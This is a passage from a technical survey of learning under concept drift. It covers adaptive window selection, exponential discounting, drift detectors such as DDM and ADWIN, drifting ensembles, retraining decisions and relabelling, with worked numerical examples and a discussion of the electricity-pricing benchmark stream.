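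Solving their result for the error gives about √(νΔ), which is 0.03 instead of 0.1 in the example with Δ = 0.0001. Clean labels help because a bad rule soon contradicts an example. With noisy labels, every rule makes some mistakes, so the learner needs many more examples to tell which of two similar rules is better.

Bartlett (1992) also let the distribution of the examples drift in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*. His upper bound on the error falls in proportion to ν/t, where t is the number of examples, until it reaches a floor that depends on the drift rate. More data from the same stream then do not improve the guarantee. Long (1998) reached the rate (νΔ)^(1/3) for noisy labels and drift in both factors of the joint distribution in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*. Barve and Long (1996) had already shown in *On the Complexity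 of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate given only the limit Δ.

Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes can take too much computing time. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives a faster method for learning linear classifiers when each label has a limited probability of being wrong. The method uses blocks of about Δ^(−2/3) examples, and its excess error again grows with the cube root of Δ.

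All these methods need Δ to set the window, and a wrong guess can make the sampling term or the drift term large. In the example with ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, an analyst who assumed a drift of 0.01 would train on 46 examples, with a sampling term of 0.46. One who assumed 0.0000001 would train on 100,000 examples, and the drift term would again exceed 1.

### Letting the data set the window

Measuring Δ directly is often impossible, because each distribution in the stream supplies only one example. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed that a learner can choose a nearly optimal window without knowing or estimating the drift rate. This solved a problem that Hanneke and Yang had posed in 2019. Their algorithm doubles the window until the data show that doubling it again might do harm:

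1. Start with r = 1.
2. Compare the latest r examples with the latest 2r. Find the classifier in the family whose error rate differs most between the two sets, and call the difference D(r).
3. If D(r) is at most 4·S(r), double r and return to step 2, as long as the history contains 2r examples. S(r) is a bound on the sampling error from r examples, roughly √(ν/r).
4. Otherwise stop, and train on the latest r examples.

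Ordinary training can do the search over every classifier in the family. The algorithm flips the labels of the newer r examples, leaves the older r alone and trains a classifier on all 2r. If the relationship has not changed, the flipped labels contradict the older ones, no classifier does much better than chance, and D(r) is close to 0. If every label has reversed, the flipped labels agree with the older ones, so a single classifier can fit them all and D(r) reaches its maximum of one half.

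Doubling the window lowers the bound on the sampling error by a factor of √2 and raises the drift error by at most the true difference between the two sets, which D(r) estimates. If D(r) is small, doubling cannot make the overall bound worse. A large D(r) means that some of the latest 2r examples come from a substantially different distribution, and every longer window includes those examples too.

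With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window chosen in hindsight, plus a tiny term for trying several windows. If there is no drift, the window covers more than half the history and the error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. An algorithm with a fixed Δ would keep using (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) examples, however much data accumulated.

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can also do better when the distribution keeps changing but past distributions all stay close to the current one. In one of their examples, the labels in two tiny intervals flip back and forth, so each distribution differs from the previous one by Δ, but none differs from the current one by more than Δ. With Δ = 0.001, a method that relies on the limit Δ keeps about 100 examples and can guarantee an error of order 0.1. Their algorithm can use the whole history, for an error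 of order 0.001 plus a sampling error that keeps falling as the history grows.

The guarantee holds only up to constant factors, and these matter in practice. Suppose the algorithm runs on SEA without label noise, using linear classifiers on the three inputs (ν = 4) and S(r) = √(ν/r) with no further constants. The first change affects 8.5% of inputs, so D(r) is at most 0.0425. The threshold 4·S(r) drops below that only when r exceeds 35,000, but the block has 12,500 examples, so the algorithm would never detect the change. Its window would be the largest power of two that fits the history, and the learned boundary would stay at the old threshold for about 8,200 examples after the change, compared with 1,250 for the fixed window of 2,500.

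S(r) is so cautious because it has to hold for every possible distribution. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns how often each of many items occurs and estimates the sampling error from the data instead. The earlier algorithm assumes a sampling error of √(k/r), where k is the number of items, which must be known and fixed. An online shop's catalogue changes all the time, and most sales may come from a few products. If 100 of 10,000 products account for nearly all sales, the assumed sampling error is about ten times too large, which makes the window about 4.6 times too long under steady drift.

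### Testing whether old data do harm

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare trained models instead of distributions. Their rule is to prefer the model trained on more data unless it appears significantly worse on recent data. Data arrive in periods, such as weeks, with B examples in each. For every window of k periods, the method trains a model and tests it against the models from all shorter windows. The test against a window of i periods asks

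(loss of the k-model on the latest i periods) − (loss of the i-model on the same periods) ≤ τ(i)

where τ(i) is a threshold that gets stricter as i grows. A window is admissible if it passes every test, and the method uses the longest admissible window. Huang and Wang summarize this as "expansion until proven guilty".

With d adjustable parameters, the threshold is about d/(B·i) for well-behaved losses such as squared error, and about the square root of that for less regular ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chance alone would produce an excess loss of about this size.

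When the average moves steadily, the method's caution makes it keep too much history. With squared error, the test compares the mean of the longer window with the mean of the shorter one. Suppose σ = 1 and the test allows a gap of up to two standard errors of the shorter window's mean, or 2/√i for a window of i examples. With v = 0.001, and ignoring chance differences, the longest admissible window is about 480 examples, almost four times the ideal 126. Its total error is 0.24, or 2.2 times the minimum, but the method does not require v as an input. Using the full history after 10,000 examples gives an error of 5.

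Huang and Wang measure drift by counting quasi-stationary segments, stretches in which the best parameters vary by no more than the sampling error of a model trained on the whole stretch. The total excess loss is proportional to the number of segments, again apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in general. This count ignores changes too small to matter. If the best value of a single parameter alternates between two numbers 0.01 apart for 10,000 periods of one example each, it moves a total of 100, but the whole stream can count as one segment.

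Training a model for every possible window takes a lot of compute, so the practical version tries only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, periods, plus the previous window extended by one period. It also deletes all data older than the chosen window.

A test of the adaptive method used emergency department visits in New York City to decide how many nurses to schedule each week. Relying on data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using the previous week alone. The adaptive method lowered the cost by between 3% and 64%, depending on the alternative.

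The formula for the thresholds contains a constant that the user has to set. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, replace the formula with a simulation. For each shorter window, they draw new samples from its data with replacement, retrain on each sample and record how much worse the retrained models do on the original window. The threshold is a high percentile of these differences, for example the 90th, and represents how much worse a model might be through chance alone.

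Li and colleagues apply this to forecasts of Value-at-Risk, a loss level that a portfolio should rarely exceed. Analysts commonly use the latest 250 or 500 trading days. After a shock, a fixed window mixes the new extreme losses with earlier calm days, so it may understate the risk. In their tests on market data, both adaptive methods had lower cumulative forecast losses than fixed windows or the full history, and responded sooner to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. The simulated thresholds often improved on Huang and Wang's formula.

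### The best window differs between streams

The same trade-off arises when an analyst uses past data to choose between models. A long stretch of test data gives a precise comparison, but it may reflect how the models performed under old conditions. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) presents an adaptive window method that estimates the sampling error and bias of each candidate window from the data, then picks the window with the smallest sum of the two. To choose among many models, the method compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament.

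They tested it on two real streams. The first is 118,883 machine-learning papers posted to the online archive arXiv over 200 weeks. The task was to estimate each week's share of papers on deep learning, which drifted slowly, and the candidate estimates averaged over different stretches of the past. The second is 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, in which prices moved more abruptly. The candidates there were ten price models, trained on different stretches of the past with two learning algorithms. The table shows the chosen model's error for test windows of different lengths, in weeks for arXiv and months for Dubai. The two rows use different units.

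| Test window, in periods | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, excess squared error × 1,000 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Dubai, squared error of the log price | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.071 |

Both streams have fewer than 256 periods, so the 256-period window covers their full history. This window is nearly the best for the arXiv data, with an error 12% above the minimum, but the worst for the Dubai data, at 38% above. Han and colleagues conclude that the best window is long for stationary artificial data, medium for arXiv and short for Dubai.

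The adaptive window's error was about 40% above the lowest in the table on the arXiv data and 3% above the lowest on the Dubai data. But every fixed window that beat it on one stream did worse than it on the other, and an analyst would not have known beforehand which window to use.

### When examples depend on each other

Every formula in this section assumes that the examples are independent given their distributions, but real streams often violate this. Electricity prices that are high at noon are usually still high half an hour later, so the second observation adds little information. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the standard remedy of dividing the sequence into nearly independent blocks and counting the blocks instead of the examples.

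If the noise in neighbouring observations has a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, then n observations determine an average about as precisely as n/19 independent ones. In the formula for steady drift, σ² becomes 19σ², and the best window grows from 126 examples to about 336. That window is best for estimating the underlying average, but a very short one can be better for predicting the next observation, because persistent noise is partly predictable from the latest values.

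Dependence also misleads adaptive methods. With the same correlation, the sampling error is 4.4 times as large as the independence formula predicts. Thresholds based on that formula are too low, so a method may mistake an ordinary run of similar values for drift and shorten the window when it needs more data. Li and colleagues avoid this by resampling blocks of consecutive days instead of single days. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) lists several theoretical results that allow dependence, including work by Hanneke and Yang and by Kuznetsov and Mohri. But such bounds either assume a limited drift rate or are uninformative unless the distributions within some chosen window are close to the current one.

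The formulas also assume that labels arrive immediately. If they arrive 1,000 examples late, the steadily moving average has already shifted by 1 before the newest observation becomes available. The best window then shrinks from 126 to about 31 examples, but this only reduces the total error from 1.07 to 1.03, because no choice of window can make up for the delay.

The bound is also weak for complex models because it grows with ν. For a family with a VC dimension ν of one million, even a drift of 0.0000001 per example gives terms of 0.46, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Such models may still predict well, but the theory gives no useful estimate of how much history they need.

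Finally, these methods only consider unbroken stretches of data that end at the present. A shop predicting December sales might learn more from last December than from November, but a window that reaches back that far also includes the eleven months in between. Huang and Wang's faster version may already have deleted last December's data. Han and colleagues name seasonal patterns as a problem for future work.

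## Ways to discard, discount or relabel old data

A sliding window gives full weight to the latest W examples and none to older ones. Other methods gradually reduce the weight of old examples, keep them until there is evidence of a change, divide them among several models and combine the models' predictions by voting, or relabel them to match the current concept.

### Exponential weights

Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of every past example by a factor α, slightly below 1, each time a new example arrives. An example that arrived k steps ago then has weight α^k. Training on the whole weighted history produces a model that depends mostly on recent data. Naive Bayes doesn't need to store the history, because it can multiply all its counts by α before adding each new example.

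Two quantities describe how much data the weights retain. The half-life h is the number of steps after which a weight has halved, which is about 0.69/(1 − α). The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Over a long history, the weights add up to 1/(1 − α) and their squares to 1/(1 − α²), so the effective sample size is (1 + α)/(1 − α).

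The average age of the data, counting each example by its weight, is α/(1 − α). If α = 1 − 2/(W + 1), the effective sample size is W and the average age is (W − 1)/2, the same as in a sliding window of W examples. Under steady drift the two methods therefore have the same lag and the same noise. For the average that moved by 0.001 per example, the best effective sample size is again 126. The matching half-life is only about 0.35·W:

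| Sliding window | Matching α | Matching half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 0.9843 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.9980 | 347 |
| 2,500 | 0.9992 | 866 |

An analyst who sets a half-life of 1,000 is therefore using about as much data as a window of 2,900.

Suppose an abrupt change reverses the labels in some region, and the labels contain no noise. As on SEA, a model trained on a window of 2,500 examples switches to the new label after 1,250 examples. With the matching exponential weights, it switches after one half-life, or 866 examples. But after 2,500 examples, the window contains no old data, while old data still have 13.5% of the exponential weight. This doesn't affect a classifier that only picks the more likely label, but it makes predicted probabilities less accurate.

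Under exponential weights, the length of the old period hardly matters as long as it covered several half-lives. When the old label was 95% certain and the new one is 70% certain, retraining on the full history needed four and a half years to correct a label after two years of old data. With exponential weights, the data favour the new label once the old period's share of the weight falls below 0.4/(0.9 + 0.4) = 31%. This takes 1.7 half-lives, or about five months if the half-life is three months.

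Exponential weights, like a window, depend only on an example's age, so they discount an example in an unchanged part of the input space as fast as one whose label is now wrong. They also leave little data about rare inputs. With an effective sample size of 2,500, a region that holds 1% of the inputs has the equivalent of 25 examples.

Some learners cannot use weights. For them, a program can store examples and keep each one with probability α at every step, so that an example survives k steps with probability α^k. The program stores about W/2 examples at a time, so there is more noise than with weights. Bifet, Read and colleagues propose a related idea in *Efficient Data Stream Classification*, a window that keeps some older examples beside the most recent ones.

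### Alarms from the error rate

Discounting forgets at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. A drift detector instead triggers forgetting when it finds evidence of change. In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced one of the most widely used, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). Its input is a sequence of right and wrong predictions. After i predictions, it computes the error rate p_i since the last reset and its standard deviation

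s_i = √(p_i · (1 − p_i)/i)

If the distribution is stable, the error rate of a learning model should fall or level off. DDM therefore remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, and compares later values with them:

- If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts storing examples.
- If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3·s_min, DDM declares drift. The learner discards the old model and trains a new one on the examples stored since the warning.

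If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of 1,000 predictions and then, after an abrupt change, on 30%. Before the change, the standard deviation of the error rate is s_min = √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095. The warning level is two standard deviations above 10%, at 11.9%, and the drift level is three above, at 12.8%. After 50 more predictions, with 15 errors, the overall error rate is 115/1,050 = 11.0%. Adding its standard deviation of 1.0 points gives 11.9%, which triggers the warning. The sum reaches the drift level about 104 predictions after the change, and the new model starts with the roughly 55 examples seen since the warning.

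DDM has the same problem as full-history retraining. Its error rate p_i averages over all predictions since the last reset, so a long stable period dilutes the new errors. With these error rates, DDM detects the change after about 3·√n predictions, where n is the number of predictions before the change. Khan and Sadaoui describe a later variant, RDDM, that discards outdated predictions from the statistics for this reason. Another variant, EDDM, tracks the distance between successive errors. It is better suited to moderately slow drift, but noise makes it raise more false alarms.

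Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams with 1,000 examples per concept. In one of them, a sine curve separates the two classes and the labels reverse at each change. Without DDM, a decision tree had an error of 49.0%, close to the 50% expected when equal numbers of old and new examples support opposite labels. With DDM, its error was 8.1%. The error of a perceptron, a simple linear model, fell only from 12.6% to 11.5%, because it had already relearned most of the reversed labels without DDM. On a stream with gradual drift, DDM reduced the tree's error from 20.5% to 10.9% but hardly helped a neural network. DDM also detected no drift in a census data set from a single point in time, which should contain none.

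### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. The algorithm keeps a window of recent values, usually 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. After each new value, it tries every possible split of the window and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any split, ADWIN signals drift and drops the oldest value. As *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* explains, it repeats this until no split shows a significant difference. ADWIN also outputs the window's length, and the learner can train on the examples inside that window.

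The threshold is

ε = √( (1/2) · (1/n_old + 1/n_new) · ln(4n/δ) )

where n_old and n_new are the lengths of the two parts, n is the length of the whole window, and δ sets how often false alarms may occur. Khan and Sadaoui write the formula with the harmonic mean of the two lengths, which would lower the threshold by a factor of √2.

Take the same classifier, whose error rises from 10% to 30% after 1,000 predictions, and set δ = 0.002. After 100 further predictions, the threshold for a split at the moment of change is 0.28, so the difference of 0.20 is not yet significant. It becomes significant after 226. The table gives the delay for longer stable periods, assuming that errors arrive at exactly these rates:

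| Predictions before the change | DDM warning | DDM alarm | ADWIN alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 104 | 226 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 308 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 476 | 957 | 240 |

ADWIN's delay in detecting drift barely changes with the length of the window, because it can always compare the newest errors with the rest. It is slow on short histories because its threshold is set for the most variable errors possible, those of a classifier that is wrong half the time.

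An alarm does not remove all the old data at once. Just after the first alarm in the example, dropping a few old values raises the threshold above the observed difference again, so nearly 1,000 old values remain. A model trained on this window would still learn mostly the old concept. New values outnumber old ones only after about 354 predictions. Faster implementations of ADWIN group old values into large buckets and drop a whole bucket at a time, which removes old data sooner but less precisely.

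Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on ADWIN's rates of false alarms and missed changes. DDM has no such guarantee. After every prediction, it compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far, which may have been low by chance.

Other detectors keep an exponentially weighted average of the errors. With a weight of 0.2 for the newest prediction, a setting that Khan and Sadaoui mention, the average has an effective sample size of only nine. If the usual error rate is 10%, an alarm level three standard deviations above it is 0.4. Two mistakes in a row occur about once every 110 predictions at that error rate, and they move the average from 0.1 to 0.42, which triggers a false alarm. A smaller weight or a higher alarm level prevents most of these false alarms but delays the true ones.

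### Why tests on inputs alone miss real drift

DDM and ADWIN detect drift from prediction errors, which can't be computed until labels arrive. Some detectors compare inputs instead, so they don't need labels. D3, for example, trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from older ones and signals drift if the classifier's AUC exceeds a threshold.

A test that uses only the inputs x₁, …, x_n cannot detect a change in P(y given x) while P(x) stays the same. The probability of an alarm depends only on how the inputs are distributed. If real drift leaves that distribution unchanged, an alarm after the drift is exactly as likely as a false alarm in a stable stream. More inputs or a better algorithm doesn't help. The confidence scores of a frozen model don't help either, because the model computes them from the same inputs.

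D3 would therefore do no better than random alarms on SEA, where the input distribution never changes. In the spam example, it could detect that spammers send less, but not that the user's tastes have changed.

### Ensembles of models from different periods

An ensemble combines the votes of several models, so it can forget old data by removing a model or reducing its vote. Street and Kim's SEA algorithm trains a tree on each successive block of data and gives all the trees equal votes. Each new tree replaces the weakest member of the ensemble, judged by accuracy and contribution to the ensemble's diversity. The ensemble has a fixed size, so memory use stays roughly constant however long the stream runs.

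Equal votes make the ensemble slow to adapt to drift. Suppose it has 25 trees, each trained on 500 examples, and each new tree replaces an outdated one. The new trees have a majority only once there are 13 of them, which takes 6,500 examples. A single model trained on a sliding window of 12,500 examples would take about as long to adapt.

The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (AWE) reduces this delay by giving each member a weight based on its performance on the newest block:

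weight = (error of random guessing) − (error of the member)

The accuracy-weighted ensemble (AWE) weights each member by the error of random guessing minus the member's own error on the newest block. Both errors are averages of (1 − q)², where q is the probability given to the correct label. With two classes, guessing in proportion to their frequencies has an error of p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class. When the threshold in the SEA data rises from 7 to 9.5, this error is 0.248. A tree that learned the old threshold perfectly makes every prediction with certainty but is wrong on 20.6% of the inputs, so its weight is 0.248 − 0.206 = 0.042. A new tree that is wrong on 2% has a weight of 0.228. Four new trees outvote 21 old ones, so the ensemble changes its answer after four blocks instead of the thirteen it would need with equal votes. AWE drops any member that does no better than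 guessing.

Block size is still hard to choose. Brzezinski and Stefanowski explain that larger blocks produce better trees but may contain more than one concept, while small blocks separate the concepts but produce weak trees. The Accuracy Updated Ensemble (AUE) reduces this problem by continuing to train its members on later blocks, so it matters less if a member's first block is small.

Other ensembles don't need blocks. Kolter and Maloof's Dynamic Weighted Majority reduces a member's weight whenever it makes a mistake, and periodically adds a new member if the ensemble performs badly. If weights start at 1 and each mistake multiplies a member's weight by 0.9, a member with 20 mistakes in 100 predictions falls to 0.12, while one with 2 mistakes is still at 0.81. In online bagging, each member trains on each new example a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution, which makes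 the members differ. Online bagging neither reweights nor removes members, so it adapts slowly to drift.

Adaptive Random Forest uses online bagging, in which each tree trains on each example six times on average, and gives every tree its own drift detector, often ADWIN. When a tree's detector warns of a change, a replacement tree starts training in the background. If the detector then signals drift, the replacement takes the old tree's place. A false alarm in one detector therefore affects only that tree, and the other trees keep what they learned from older data.

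Ensembles can also help when a concept returns, because the weight of a surviving old member rises again as soon as its accuracy does, without any relearning. But a weight applies to the whole model. When the user took up prize competitions, the old filters became wrong only about messages with "prize", yet lowering their weight also reduces their influence on all other mail. The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree instead monitors the branches of a single tree and replaces only those whose accuracy falls.

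### After an alarm: how much new data is enough

A detector may signal drift when few new examples exist. By Kuncheva and Žliobaitė's approximation, a model trained on n new examples becomes better than the old one once n exceeds 2f/J, where f reflects how hard the problem is to learn and J is the old model's extra error. A handful of examples is enough for the two bell curves, but a problem with f = 3 and the same J of 10.3 points needs about 58. For that problem, a model trained on only the 55 that DDM stored in the example would be slightly worse than the old one.

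An analyst rarely knows f or J. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose CALIPER, a test that decides when to retrain without training the actual model. It is for time series whose next state depends on the current one, such as readings from several sensors in a car. Its input is the data since the alarm. After each new observation, it does the following:

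1. Rescale the data and pair each observation with its successor. The latest pair serves as a test.
2. Weight the earlier pairs by e^(−θr), where r is their distance from the test observation divided by the average distance. A larger θ concentrates the weight on closer neighbours. For the largest θ, the effective sample size must be at least 3(d + 1), where d is the number of measured variables. Otherwise, wait for more data.
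3. For seven values of θ from 0 to 16, fit a weighted linear regression to the earlier pairs and use it to predict the latest observation from the one before it. Add the prediction error to a running total for that θ.
4. If the total never increases from one θ to the next larger one, retrain on all data since the alarm.

The effective sample size has the same formula as for exponential weights, but the weights depend on distance instead of age. With five sensors, this size must reach 18. At θ = 16, an observation at a tenth of the average distance has weight 0.2 and one at the average distance has almost none, so the window must contain many close neighbours to reach 18. If closer neighbours give better predictions, the data since the alarm contain enough local structure for a model to learn.

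Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with fixed training sizes and with updating the model continuously. The table gives the average squared error of forecasts 1, 15 and 30 steps ahead, with alarms from ADWIN, on human motion data and on a simulated chemical plant:

| Data and learner | CALIPER | 128 examples | 512 examples | 2,048 examples | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, neural network | 7.1 | 9.9 | 23.9 | 11.0 | 412.6 |
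| Motion, randomized trees | 9.6 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 37.6 |
| Plant, neural network | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 3.70 |
| Plant, randomized trees | 1.82 | 1.65 | 2.14 | 2.70 | 1.53 |

CALIPER did better than every alternative in the first three rows. In the last row, a fixed size of 128 and continuous updates both did better than CALIPER. The best fixed size varied between data sets and learners, and CALIPER came close to it without tuning for each data set. It added almost no computing time.

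These experiments all concern forecasting. In SEA and other streams of independent examples, the next input does not depend on the current one, so close neighbours predict it no better than distant ones and CALIPER has nothing to measure. In classification, CALIPER would also leave out the labels, so it would not show whether there were enough data to learn a new P(y given x). Fujiwara and colleagues note that distances become unreliable with very many variables.

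Even with enough new data, retraining may not be worthwhile. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) give the example of a real estate firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, a detector may signal drift, but retraining would barely improve customers' answers. Their method, CARA, uses the old model's mistakes on recent data to estimate the cost of keeping it, giving more weight to mistakes on data similar to customers' queries. One version retrains the model when this cost exceeds a threshold, and another when the accumulated cost does.

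Suppose one retraining counts as much as 150 wrong answers, and a model makes 3 more wrong answers in each batch of queries than in the one before. Retraining every n batches averages the equivalent of 150/n + 3(n − 1)/2 additional wrong answers per batch, which is lowest at n = 10. In tests on real data, CARA, an algorithm that weighs retraining against the errors of an outdated model, was more accurate than standard drift detectors and retrained less often.

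### Relabelling old records

All these methods reduce the influence of old examples. When a changed definition caused the drift, it may be possible to keep the examples and correct their labels instead. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) considers organizations that label data by explicit rules. A bank might call a transaction suspicious if it is foreign or its amount exceeds 5,000, and later lower the limit to 3,000. Some old transactions then have the wrong label, and the bank knows which rule to apply to correct them.

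Suppose the bank has 100,000 past transactions, 20,000 of which are between 3,000 and 5,000, and a tenth of those are foreign. The new rule changes the labels of the 18,000 domestic ones in that range. A model retrained on old and new transactions without relabelling would keep classifying them as normal until another 18,000 arrived, which at the old rate would take 100,000 new transactions. After relabelling, the old transactions follow the same P(y given x) as the new ones, so a flexible model can use all of them, even if the inputs have shifted.

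The bank could apply the new rule to the whole archive, but this may be slow if the rule combines several databases. Lamaakal's method tries to avoid most of the work:

1. Compare the two rules and list what changed.
2. Use records of how each old label came about to set aside those that cannot have changed. A foreign transaction is suspicious whatever its amount, so the new limit doesn't affect it. Similarly, if a rule requires two conditions and an unchanged one is false, the label stays negative.
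3. Apply the new rule to the remaining records.
4. Update the model on the relabelled records, together with a sample of unaffected ones so that it doesn't lose what is still correct.

The bank still needs a model because the rule may depend on information the bank can't get in time when a transaction comes in. If the new rule requires human judgment, people label a selection of the affected records.

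Lamaakal tested the method on four data sets, covering payments, census records, network traffic and citations between papers. The table shows averages over five kinds of rule change:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of old records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| Retrain after ADWIN alarms | 87.6% | 28.4% | 441 s |
| Update on the latest 20% of records | 88.5% | 20.0% | 389 s |
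| Relabel all records and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |
| Relabel selectively and update | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |

Relabelling gained about four points over the window because the model could learn the new rule from the whole archive. The selective method found 94.6% of the records whose labels had changed. In theory it should miss none if the rules can run automatically and the bank's records are complete, so the implementation evidently does not fully meet those conditions. The rule changes were artificial, and real revisions may be messier.

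Relabelling fails if the new rule uses information that nobody recorded. If the bank now also checks whether a customer is using an unfamiliar device, old transactions without device data cannot be relabelled automatically. Relabelling also does not help when behaviour changes but the definition of fraud does not. If fraudsters adopt a new method, the old labels are still correct, and no rule can turn the old transactions into examples of the new fraud.

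### Is drift detection ill-posed?

A drift detector has to infer that a change took place, whereas an organization that changes a rule already knows. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that the detector's task is ill-posed. The goal is to learn whether the distribution differs between two points in time, but a detector can only compare samples collected over two stretches of time, and the result depends on where those stretches begin and end.

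In their example, the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 rises steadily from 0 to 10. If the detector splits the data in the middle, the two halves have means of about 2.5 and 7.5 and standard deviations of about 1.8. If it splits after the first tenth, the older part closely resembles the starting distribution, but the newer part has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.8. Wherever the split falls, the means differ by 5 instead of 10, and neither of these splits reproduces both the first distribution and the last. For an abrupt change, the comparison is accurate only if the split falls at the moment of change, which the detector is supposed to find.

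Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that researchers usually cannot check whether a detector's alarms are correct, because real streams do not come with labels for drift. Researchers therefore treat higher prediction accuracy as evidence that a detector works. Correctly detecting drift may improve accuracy, but better accuracy does not imply that the detector found drift. Detectors that raise more alarms tend to do better, up to a point, perhaps because they cause more frequent retraining on recent data. Where neighbouring examples resemble each other, even random alarms can raise accuracy. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' own tests on eleven streams, forests retrained on a fixed schedule often matched or beat methods with detectors.

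A defender of detectors could answer that an alarm can be a claim about the observed errors rather than about the underlying distributions at two instants. An ADWIN alarm means that the average error in one part of a window differed from the average in the other by more than chance would explain. That can be true without an exact date for the change, and every statement about change depends on a time scale. But ADWIN's limit on false alarms assumes independent errors, so on streams where errors come in runs, an alarm may reflect only a short run of high errors.

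Analysts can sometimes check a drift alarm against known events, such as a sensor replacement or a change in a bank's rules. They can also keep the old model running after an alarm and compare its errors with the new model's on later examples. If the new model makes fewer errors, the switch was worthwhile, but the alarm may not have been useful, since retraining at another time might have helped as much. A fairer test would compare retraining after alarms with the same number of retrainings at fixed or random times.

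The case for detectors is strongest when retraining is expensive, because regular retraining then wastes money during stable periods. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis support part of this argument, since CARA lowered total costs by choosing when to retrain. But they compared it with drift detectors, which they found cause unnecessary retraining through false alarms. The timing of retraining can therefore matter even if a drift signal alone is a poor guide to it.

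Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for drift detection. They want detectors to identify where in the data a change occurred and what form it took, because that would help in deciding how to respond.

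## The electricity-pricing stream

Researchers most often test methods for drift on one real stream, half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia. In *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) counted more than 70 experiments with it by the end of 2013, and new ones were still appearing in late 2026. Methods that forget old data tend to score well on this stream, mostly because the label seldom changes from one half hour to the next rather than because of drift.

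### What the records contain

Michael Harries, one of the developers of Splice, published the data in 1999 in a technical report, *Splice-2 Comparative Evaluation: Electricity Pricing*. The 45,312 records run from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998, with 48 a day. Supply and demand determined the price, which could change every five minutes, and transfers of power to and from the neighbouring state of Victoria helped even it out.

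A record is labeled UP if the price in New South Wales is above its average over the previous 24 hours, and DOWN if it is below. About 57.5% of the records are DOWN. If the price peaks at six in the evening and then falls slowly, the label can stay UP for hours, so the task is not quite predicting whether the price will rise or fall, as papers often describe it.

The most widely used version, *electricity* (Harries, Gama and Bifet, 2014), has eight inputs: the date, the day of the week, the half hour of the day, the price and demand in each of the two states, and the scheduled transfer between them. Every column except the day of the week runs from 0 to 1. The data-sharing site OpenML (2022) also hosts a later copy of this file.

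Other versions have fewer columns or records. Žliobaitė and Bifet's group left out the date and both prices, while Kuncheva and Žliobaitė kept only the day, the time and the demand in New South Wales. R Documentation's *The ELEC2 Data Set* describes a version with four inputs and only the 27,552 records without missing values. Accuracies from different versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

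The most important difference between versions is whether they include the New South Wales price. If that column holds the price the label refers to, anyone who stored the last 48 prices could calculate the label without any learning. A classifier that processes one record at a time has no access to the 24-hour average, so it has to infer from recent labelled records which prices currently count as high. If the average is 20 dollars one week and 40 the next, a price of 30 is UP in the first week and DOWN in the second. This is real drift, and it goes on all the time, even when nothing unusual happens in the market. A model trained on the full history would learn a single compromise threshold for the whole two and a half years.

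### The market opens to other states

On 2 May 1997, about 38% of the way through the stream by row count, a trial national market opened, allowing wholesale electricity sales between New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. Producers with a surplus could now sell it in a neighbouring region, which dampened prices.

Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, measured how much the stream changed around each date by comparing the 30 days before it with the 30 days after it. They sorted each numeric column into five bins and used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance between the input distributions jumped on 2 May 1997. The Victorian price, Victorian demand and transfer columns caused most of the jump. All three had been constant until that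 day and varied afterwards. The proportions of UP and DOWN changed little.

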